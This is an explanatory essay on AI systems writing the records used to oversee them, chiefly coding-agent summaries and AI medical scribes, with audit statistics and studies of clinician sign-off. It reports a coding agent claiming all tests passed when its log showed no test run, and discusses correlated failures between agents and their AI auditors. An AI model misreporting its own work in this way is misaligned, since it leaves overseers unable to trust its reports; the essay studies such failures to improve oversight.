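# When an AI system writes the records used to oversee it

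## What oversight records are for, and what changes when the overseen AI writes them

An *oversight record* is any document that someone later relies on to judge what happened in a piece of work, and why. Examples include clinical notes, police reports, incident reports and the descriptions programmers attach to code changes. A good record contains both facts and someone's reasoning about them, and the law sometimes specifies what must be included. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a government agency that acts must compile the information it considered, the alternatives it evaluated and the reasons for its choice, and courts can then review that file to see whether the agency acted rationally and lawfully.

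AI systems now draft many of these documents. Sometimes the record describes the work of the same AI system that drafted it, and a person is responsible for checking that work. An AI system whose work a person is responsible for checking is called an *overseen system*.

### Who acts, who writes, who signs, who reviews

Every oversight record involves four roles. Someone does the work, someone writes it up, someone approves the write-up and takes responsibility for it (the *signer*), and someone who was not present later has to judge the work from the record (the *later reviewer*, such as an auditor, a court, the next doctor or the next programmer).

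Suppose a small online shop's invoices show the wrong sales tax. The shop's developer gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. The agent changes the code. It also writes the summary, because it has just done the work and writes faster than anyone else. It reports that the tax rounding is fixed and all the tests pass. The developer reads this, glances at the changed lines and approves them. A year later a customer complains, and a new programmer goes back to the summary to find out what happened. Nobody really decided that the agent should both do the work and write the record of it; the tool writes a summary by default.

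That summary is a *narrative record*, an account in prose. The software around the agent usually keeps a second record, the *execution log*, which lists the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The agent does not write the log, so the two can disagree. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported that all tests passed, when the log held only text searches through the test files and no test run. An *unfaithful claim* is a statement in an agent's report that the log contradicts or does not support. An *omission* is something that happened or was said but is missing from the record.

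In clinics and police departments, a person usually does the work and the AI system only writes the record, using a *source recording* (the audio, video or transcript of the event). The *first draft* is what the system produces before any person edits it. In these cases the signer was present at the event, which ought to help them check the draft.

### A record that repeats the mistake

Suppose the agent in the shop thinks the tax rule requires rounding the tax on each line of an invoice, when it actually requires rounding the total. The agent changes the code to match that belief, then reports that the rounding is now correct. The code and the report are wrong for the same reason, so a reader who does not know the rule sees only that they agree.

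An *independent record* is one whose errors do not share a cause with the errors it should reveal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents complete 1,000 tasks and 50 contain an error. An independent record shows the error 80% of the time, so 40 errors are visible. A reviewer catches 90% of those, or 36, and raises no false alarms. That leaves 14 faulty tasks among the 964 that pass, or 1.5%.

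Now suppose the misunderstanding behind an error also hides it from the record in 70% of the cases where it would have shown. Only 12 errors are visible. An equally careful reviewer catches about 11 of them, and 4.0% of the tasks that pass are faulty. Without review the figure would have been 5.0%, so most of the benefit of reviewing is lost. A better reviewer would barely help, because even a perfect one could catch only the 12. Someone who estimated the system's error rate from these records would also put it too low, at 1.2%.

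Engineers call this common-cause failure and have worried about it for decades. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies their methods to auditing AI agents. If an agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, that probability is 1% when the misses are uncorrelated and 10% when they always coincide, in which case the auditor adds nothing. The beta factor, in reliability engineering, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The paper is about auditors, but a record can fail in the same way. In the invented case above, the record fails to show 38 errors, at least 28 of them because of the shared misunderstanding.

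Using a different author reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everybody. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it. The agent's own narrative scores 0, and a log scores 1 if the agent cannot edit it but the agent's provider can.

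A later reviewer learns very little from the word "verified" alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the actor, and what rule determined when to stop. Where full separation is impossible, the record should state the assumptions that the checker and the actor share.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that even a provably unaltered log can fail to establish the fact a reviewer needs. For example, the shop's log could prove that the agent edited the tax file at 11:40 on a Tuesday without showing whether the agent had the tax rule right.

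### A record of reasoning that nobody did

A record can do harm even when it gets every event right. Suppose a drafting tool adds a sentence to a clinician's note on a patient with chest pain, saying that the clinician considered a blood clot in the lung and ruled it out. The tool adds it because notes about chest pain usually include such a sentence. The patient has no clot, and the tests and times in the note are correct, but the clinician never thought about a clot. The note contains *unperformed reasoning*, which is reasoning that a record attributes to a person who did not do it.

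It matters because a later reviewer uses the sentence as evidence that someone looked, and may therefore decide not to look again. The strength of that evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sentence appears when the thinking took place divided by how often it appears when it did not. With invented numbers again, suppose the clinician writes the sentence in 80% of the cases where she weighed the possibility and in 10% of the cases where she did not. The ratio is 8, so a reviewer who started at even odds should now put the odds that she weighed it at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If a tool writes the same sentence equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer stays at 50%.

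The signer can restore some of the evidence by deleting the sentence when it is untrue. Suppose the tool inserts it in every note. If the clinician strikes it out in half of the cases where she had not weighed a clot, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability that she weighed one is 67%. If she strikes it out in nine out of ten such cases, the probability is 91%, slightly higher than when she wrote the sentence herself. A final note that contains the sentence looks the same either way, so someone would have to keep the first drafts and compare them with the final notes to find out how often she removes it.

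Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) report a mild real example in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*. A psychiatrist asked an actor playing a patient about hearing voices, and the AI scribe (a tool that drafts the note from the conversation) wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the translation. Bokhari and colleagues are warier because such a phrase can imply an explicit assessment that the clinician did not make in that form, or did not make at all, though this psychiatrist did ask. The same tool marked a patient's forensic history as not assessed, so a drafting tool can flag missing work as well as hide it.

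Another worry is that writing the record was part of the thinking. *AI Scribes* calls the clinical note a "cognitive artifact" because a clinician who summarizes a visit is also deciding what matters and testing hypotheses. Without the summarizing, some of that reasoning may be lost. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns that notes could become longer and less meaningful if physicians become passive editors. The evidence so far is thin, and includes impressions from a handful of clinicians in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England. Some found that the scribe struggled to capture the reasoning behind their questions, and a few said that its summaries did not bring the visit back to mind as their own notes did.

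Better measurements of text losing its value as evidence come from hiring. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short online jobs with a brief written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job posting. Before language models spread, one standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the bids studied ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

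Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when the site gave some members a tool that writes a tailored letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead. The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters were written with it.

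A job applicant is trying to persuade the reader, which a clinician writing a note mostly isn't, so the drop may be a different size for clinical notes. But the spillover plausibly still occurs. Once a later reviewer knows that a tool wrote some of the notes, they have less reason to rely on a sentence that a careful clinician wrote, unless the record makes clear who wrote it.

### Why research on trust expected a designer

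Researchers have long studied how far people should rely on machines they cannot fully inspect. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They want trust to be calibrated, meaning it should match what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

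To calibrate trust, people need information about the machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Operators can seldom observe these directly. Lee and See note that operators usually learn about them through a display, and they advise its designers to show past performance, reveal intermediate results and simplify the algorithms.

That was a sensible assumption for autopilots and pasteurization plants. An engineer chose in advance what each dial would show and could test it before anyone depended on it. A dial might still fail together with the machine, for example if both relied on the same broken sensor, but the autopilot did not decide what to display or how to word it. A coding agent writes a new account after each task, using the same model that did the task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make this point about the older theory.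 They also found that when an agent departed from its original plan, its reports tended to describe work closer to that plan, which is roughly what we would expect if the work and the report shared a cause.

Lee and See also report in their review that people's trust often follows surface features with no obvious link to a system's real capabilities, and that it tends to rise with concrete, consistent, well-organized detail. This finding looks more awkward now because language models can supply such detail whether or not the work went well.

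### The records people write

People write bad records too, and they often keep the records of their own work. Doctors write up their own visits and programmers describe their own fixes, so AI systems are not the first to both do the work and record it.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, had observers shadow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits and compared the notes, which were written without AI, with what happened. Recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems whose symptoms the doctors had documented asking about. For documented physical examinations that an observer could have seen, the figure was 53.2%. Part of the gap comes from the stock phrase "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim about all 14 systems. Without it, the confirmed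 share of symptom questions rises to 54.2%. Doctors who used the phrase had covered a median of five systems, compared with four for doctors who listed the systems directly, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the phrase about how much the doctor had asked. US payment rules had tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995, which gave doctors a motive to document more than they did, though the study cannot show that this was the reason. The study was also small, and three of the original twelve doctors withdrew once they learned its real purpose.

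Omissions are also common. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in Australia and checked the notes that interns wrote. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's care, the interns left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note recorded that the patient denied nausea. Individual interns' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%.

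Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, looked at 49 recorded visits to US veterans' clinics, where clinicians had up to 24 hours to finish a note. The notes left out most issues that patients raised, and nearly half contained information that the reviewers could not find in the visit's transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect that writing notes late adds to the omissions, but their data showed no clear pattern.

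A deeper objection is that human reasoning and AI-generated justification may be less distinct than they look. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) suggests this, speculatively by its own account, citing work by Mercier and Sperber and by Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people often construct reasons after the fact. On this view, a decision should be judged by whether its output can be verified, whatever reasoning lay behind it. That is a good argument for checking outputs, but a weaker one against the likelihood ratio, which doesn't require the clinician's stated reason to be the true cause of her decision. It only requires that she write "considered and ruled out" more often when she did consider it than when she did not.

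The 1.5% in the first calculation was therefore too low for human-written records, because it assumed a fully independent record. Suppose a human author's own misunderstanding hides the error in 40% of the cases where it would have shown. Then 2.9% of the tasks that pass are faulty, and the AI-written record, at 4.0%, is worse by about one percentage point. If it hid the error in 80% of those cases, the figure would be 4.3%, and the AI-written record would be slightly better. Which figure is closer to the truth will depend on the kind of work, and finding out requires an account of events that neither author wrote. The three hospital and clinic studies had one because the researchers put observers, cameras or microphones in the room.

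## AI scribes: what gets into the medical note

AI scribes that draft a note by listening to the consultation are often called *ambient scribes*. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that England's National Health Service had 27 such products in use in August 2026, and that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found incorrect drug names and diagnoses in records written by AI scribes.

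The clinician still does the clinical work, so an AI scribe's mistake usually affects only the record at first. Anyone who keeps the recording of the visit can in principle check the note against it.

### From conversation to note

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe made by Suki, the company behind the study. The software fetches information about the patient and the visit from the electronic health record. Speech recognition transcribes the audio and labels who is speaking. A large language model then turns the transcript into a structured note suited to the doctor's specialty, usually under the headings of a template. Singapore General Hospital built a similar scribe. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, it also labels the language of each word so that it can handle consultations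 that mix languages.

AI scribes work from audio, so they can miss what isn't said aloud. For example, a doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds nothing wrong may not say so. Maxim Topaz, who researches AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically under-record such findings, along with nonverbal cues.

Transcription loses more information. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound much alike. A patient may answer a question about antibiotic allergies with only "mm-hm", and if the speech recognizer drops it, the transcript will show no answer. Ha and colleagues (2025) tested six Canadian AI scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* and found that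 side conversations and extra speakers affected both the transcripts and the notes.

The language model can make mistakes even with a perfect transcript, because it has to select what matters and put it into clinical language. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe wrongly inferred that she was a vegetarian.

Finally, the template determines which headings the note has. If there is no obvious place for the doctor's impression, the diagnosis may be left out. A heading for a physical examination may lead the AI to add text just to fill it. Errors from any source appear in the same fluent clinical prose as the rest of the note, so someone reading only the note can't tell a misheard word from a guess.

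### A census of three scribes

The most detailed count of these errors is in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and put deliberate traps in 30 of them. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, so there were 565 notes in all. The researchers collected most of them in August 2026.

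Language models counted the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for a specific type of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript for every one of those candidates, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. Both reviewers kept 423 candidates, and GPT-5.4 upheld another 195 of the 812 they disagreed on. That left 618 findings, about one in ten of the candidates reviewed.

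At least one of these verified failures appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because Scribe A received a ready-made transcript while the other two worked from audio. The failure rate was highest for notes on the British consultations, at 43.4%, and was 18.3% for notes on the trap consultations, so the traps did not inflate the total.

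The 618 findings include repeats because several passes could report the same error. By one grouping, there were about 265 distinct errors. The largest cluster concerned allergies and medications. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another patient, who had chest pain, gave an inaudible answer about allergies. The scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. With both templates, Scribe A often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had just told the patient.

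The second-largest cluster was invented identity. When a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe sometimes made one up, and in one note it was "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, so this part of the test was harder than ordinary use. Some scribes also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Even without counting invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had a verified failure. The study did not test what happens when the record and the audio disagree, so a scribe connected to a real record might do better or worse.

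Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. A physician who was also an author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important but had not verified. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too, so they accepted 45 of 46 items in total. Most of the findings are therefore probably real, but as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, the same result would appear if clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown as an error. Including some deliberately false findings would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

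Claude Opus 5 proposed every candidate error, so the count leaves out any error it cannot notice. It was no more lenient with its own proposals, however, refuting 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5. Fox and his coauthors also sell tools for evaluating AI, which gives them an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. But they used none of their own products in the measurements, and they released their prompts and all 618 findings.

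A hospital that runs a second scribe alongside the first may still miss some errors, because two products can make the same kind of error on the same consultation. In the census, Fox and colleagues sorted the failures into 11 broad families and found 330 cases in which a family appeared in at least one product's notes on a given consultation. In 45 of those cases, it appeared in the notes of at least two products. Without knowing how often this would happen by chance, we can't say how correlated the products' failures are.

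### Acts that nobody performed

Scribes B and C recorded physical-examination findings in their notes of some telephone consultations, as though the clinician had observed them. In one consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, but Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

The description of the rash may well have been accurate, since the scribe apparently took it from what the patient said, but the scribe wrongly recorded it as something a clinician had seen. A doctor who later reads "rash" under the examination heading will assume that someone trained to recognize rashes looked at this one, and may give it more weight than a patient's account over the phone. The scribe made the same mistake with a temperature that a patient had taken at home, listing it among the measured vital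 signs, and also changed it from 37°C to an impossible 13.7°C.

Another clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". The scribe had recorded a withdrawn suggestion as a completed treatment, which is different from inventing a splint that nobody mentioned. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications of scribe errors.

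Scribes also recorded plans as finished work. A scribe recorded an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) as performed that day when the clinician still had to arrange it with reception. A choice between two antibiotics was written up as two prescriptions. When one clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, the scribe recorded that the patient had received this advice during the current visit.

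These cases show that the failure happens, but not how often. The 42 findings about telephone examinations represent about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable list of which consultations were remote. The thumb spica error came from a single consultation, though two products made it. However, the reviewing models were especially strict about this kind of error. They accepted only 25 of the 552 candidates (4.5%) in which a note allegedly presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest share for any type of error.

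Doctors also document examinations that observers cannot confirm, as Berdahl and colleagues found among emergency physicians. A doctor who does this knows whether the examination took place, but an AI scribe may add a false statement to the record without anyone having decided to make it.

### How the counting standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how far their 31.3% figure depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate again with the same evidence and settings, but with a lenient instruction in place of the strict one. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. The lenient one was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if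 it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of the same notes counted as containing a failure ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on the reviewer and the counting method. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Opus 5 as the only strict reviewer would have doubled the share of notes counted as failing. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of verified candidates by only one percentage point.

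The strict and lenient reviews agreed on the worst errors. The lenient review kept all 134 findings that the strict panel had kept, and added 889. Many of the additions concerned text under the wrong heading. The strict panel verified 4.3% of findings of this kind, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%.

Fox and colleagues say that neither rate is the true one, which seems right because people use notes for different purposes. A clinician about to sign would probably want to see everything on the lenient list. A court deciding whether an examination took place can ignore a misfiled sentence about the patient's job. But the two clinicians who checked the samples accepted all 13 candidates that the strict panel had refused, so most doctors would probably arrive at a rate higher than 31.3%.

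The size of this effect helps explain why other audits disagree. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers read the patient's part while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, about three per note, and 70% of the notes had at least one. That is more than twice the rate in the census, but well within the range Fox and colleagues produced by changing the reviewer and the instruction.

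The audits also differ on which errors are most common. Omissions were 83% of the errors in one of the two products that Biro and colleagues tested and 54% in the other. The share was 76% and 86% in two further audits that Fox and colleagues cite, but only 23.1% in the census.

Much of this gap probably comes from the strict instruction. A reviewer can confirm that a drug was invented by searching the transcript for it. Verifying an omission requires judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note, and a model looking for grounds to refute can usually argue that it did not. The panel verified 24.6% of the candidate fabrications and 6.1% of the candidate omissions. Had it accepted omissions at the higher rate, they would have made up roughly 45% of all findings, not far from the lower of the two figures from Biro and colleagues. The panel also rejected some omissions because the missing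 fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which was the reason for 10 of 40 rejections that the researchers examined.

Studies that count the same thing can get similar results. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rating their own AI-drafted notes reported an omission in 18% of them.

Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, because they have to remember something that isn't on the page. The residents in their study had read the conversation aloud, so they should have found this easier than a doctor would at the end of a full clinic. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarize, language models that compared notes with transcripts were good at recognizing notes with added or altered content, but performed close to chance when something was missing. Having a model list the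 facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped somewhat. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones.

Headlines about scribes can also mislead by changing what is counted. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests that provincial health staff ran on 20 scribes. All 20 had at least one problem (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* adds that 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed and nine fabricated information, including "no masses found" when the recording never mentioned masses.

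The testers in Ontario gave each scribe two recordings, and so two chances to fail, which makes the result sound far worse than one note in three. If 31.3% of notes contain a failure and failures are independent, then 1 − 0.687², or 53%, of scribes would fail at least once, which is about 11 of the 20. At the 70% rate from Biro and colleagues, about 18 would. The Ontario result is therefore roughly what an ordinary reader's standard would produce. The consultant Will Falk also objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that newer systems are better.

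Hallucinations look rarer when counted by sentence than by note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models, and 1.47% contained a hallucination (fabricated content). The study is affiliated with Tortus, which sells an AI scribe. At that rate, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if hallucinations occurred independently, and fewer would if they cluster.

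Vendors have also found that a scribe's measured error rate depends on how its notes are checked. Fox and colleagues describe one vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes. At another vendor, the share of notes flagged for hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when researchers counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If a hospital compares error rates from two sales brochures, the difference may therefore reflect how the vendors define errors more than how accurate their scribes are.

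### Do people write better notes?

The census had no human-written notes, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make more mistakes than the clinicians they replace. In a US Veterans Health Administration study that made this comparison, Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary-care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. The humans included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost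 of a news report, gives the scores for all five cases.

| Case | Human notes (out of 50) | AI notes (out of 50) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | Yes |
| Chest pain, both speakers masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | Yes |
| Heart failure, nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 | Yes |
| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | No |
| New patient, both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | No |

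Notes written by people scored higher than the AI notes in every case, but the case with the noisy recording accounted for more than half of the total gap. In the other four cases, the average difference was about five points. Pooled across the cases, the AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities, including freedom from hallucination, where the gap was 0.9 points out of five.

The human notes were probably better than the ones people write at work, because Reddy's note-takers wrote from a recording and, as The Hospitalist points out, outside a real clinical environment. Each case also had only three human notes. Contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual vendors, so the averages may hide some good scribes and some very poor ones.

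Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the human writers under more realistic conditions and got the opposite ranking in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*. Two Australian general practitioners saw actors in four simulated consultations and typed their own notes as they normally would, while four commercial scribes listened. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45. The overall difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with four consultations. It also depended heavily on the rater. One gave the doctors' notes an average of 27, and another gave the same notes 46.

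This kind of disagreement is a known weakness of the scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the two ratings given to each of 220 emergency department notes were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07).

In the vendor study by Palm and colleagues, AI and human notes scored nearly the same. The study used 97 recordings of real visits from October 2024. For each one, a specialist who had not been at the visit wrote a note from the same audio and transcript that Suki's software had. The human notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. The AI notes were more thorough but less accurate and much wordier. Reviewers preferred the AI notes by 47% to 39%, but found hallucinations in 31% of them, compared with 20% of the human notes. The researchers excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, so they would have left out the worst of the conditions in which Reddy's scribes did badly.

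Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that AI scribes' notes are about as good as those written by people. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* assessed 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, although the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The notes were of similar quality for adult patients, but the AI's notes were worse for children.

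The studies suggest that a person with a recording and enough time can write a more accurate note than an AI scribe, but that a busy clinician often won't write a more complete one. The interns and veterans' clinicians who left out so much, in the studies by Treloar and colleagues and Weiner and colleagues, wrote their notes on ordinary working days. Their notes are the relevant comparison for a hospital choosing between a scribe and its current notes. The better choice may also depend on the type of error, since scribes tend to score well on thoroughness and less well on accuracy.

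Some of the errors that raters find in human notes may not be errors. Foo and colleagues counted as a hallucination anything they could not verify from the transcript. One doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only the patient's weight. Another note listed specific blood tests, though the doctor had said only "let's get some blood tests done". In a third case, the doctor wrote down an unspoken plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit.

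The doctors could see their patients and knew which tests they meant to order, but the same sentences from a scribe would have been guesses. Comparing a note with its recording therefore works well for the thumb spica and the telephone examinations, where the transcript shows that the act did not happen. It works badly for a clinician's unspoken reasoning, because the transcript is the same whether the clinician had the thought or the scribe made it up.

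## Signing an AI-drafted note: clinicians and social workers

People worried about scribe errors are usually told that a professional reads and signs every draft. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check a scribe's notes and letters before adding them to a patient's record, and makes staff responsible for the record's accuracy.

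Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that signing a note protects patients only if signers are good at finding errors and look for them. They write that the published evidence doesn't address either condition. This slightly overstates the gap, since a few experiments have tested professionals on other kinds of AI output, but almost nobody has tested doctors on notes an AI scribe wrote about their own visits.

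### Why an omission is hard to see

A doctor can question a drug in the note that nobody mentioned during the visit, but to find a drug that is missing, she has to recall the visit, work out what the note should contain and compare that with the draft. This is a large part of the work of writing a note, so checking properly for omissions would take up much of the time the scribe had saved her.

Language models do badly at spotting omissions even with the whole transcript, so memory isn't the only difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to the scribe census, measured how reliably eight automated checkers scored a flawed note below a clean version of the same note. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

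### What physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, and together they rated 356.

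An omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included if she had written the note herself. A hallucination was something in the draft that never came up in the visit. An accidental inclusion was something that came up in the visit but that the draft recorded incorrectly, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. Physicians also looked for bias against vulnerable patients. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it).

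| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About a third of the drafts had at least one problem, and 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. One of these drafts left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the physician's plan. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but a smaller share of them were serious (11%, compared with 22% of hallucinations).

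The omission figure is probably too low, because physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter came more than 21 hours after.

The risk scale also hides some errors that would matter to a court. One draft contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not given, and the physician rated this 0. A 0 counts as no concern in the results, so the invented advice apparently isn't among the 41 hallucinations. If the patient later overdosed, an investigator might well want to know whether anyone had discussed substance abuse with them.

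The researchers had asked these physicians to look for errors. The physicians' ratings are therefore good evidence about the drafts, but weak evidence about how many errors they caught in the other 95% of their notes.

### How much signers edit

The scribe's vendor gave Taylor and colleagues editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

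Editing is a poor measure of error-catching, so a hospital could not reliably use these figures to find careless signers. Physicians edited 85% of the notes, although they had reported errors in only 32% of the drafts they rated. The two samples are different, but much of the editing was presumably about style or emphasis. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median change was 34.4% of the words in the 21 ear, nose and throat notes with editing data. A physician who changes nothing may also have read every line of a good draft.

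The pilot was too short to show whether physicians edit less as they get used to a scribe, and longer-term figures are scarce. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unchanged, as an early warning that physicians may be checking less carefully. But physicians should also edit less if the scribe improves. A hospital could distinguish between the two causes by comparing a few signed notes with their recordings each month. If editing fell and the signed notes contained no more errors than before, the change would probably be harmless.

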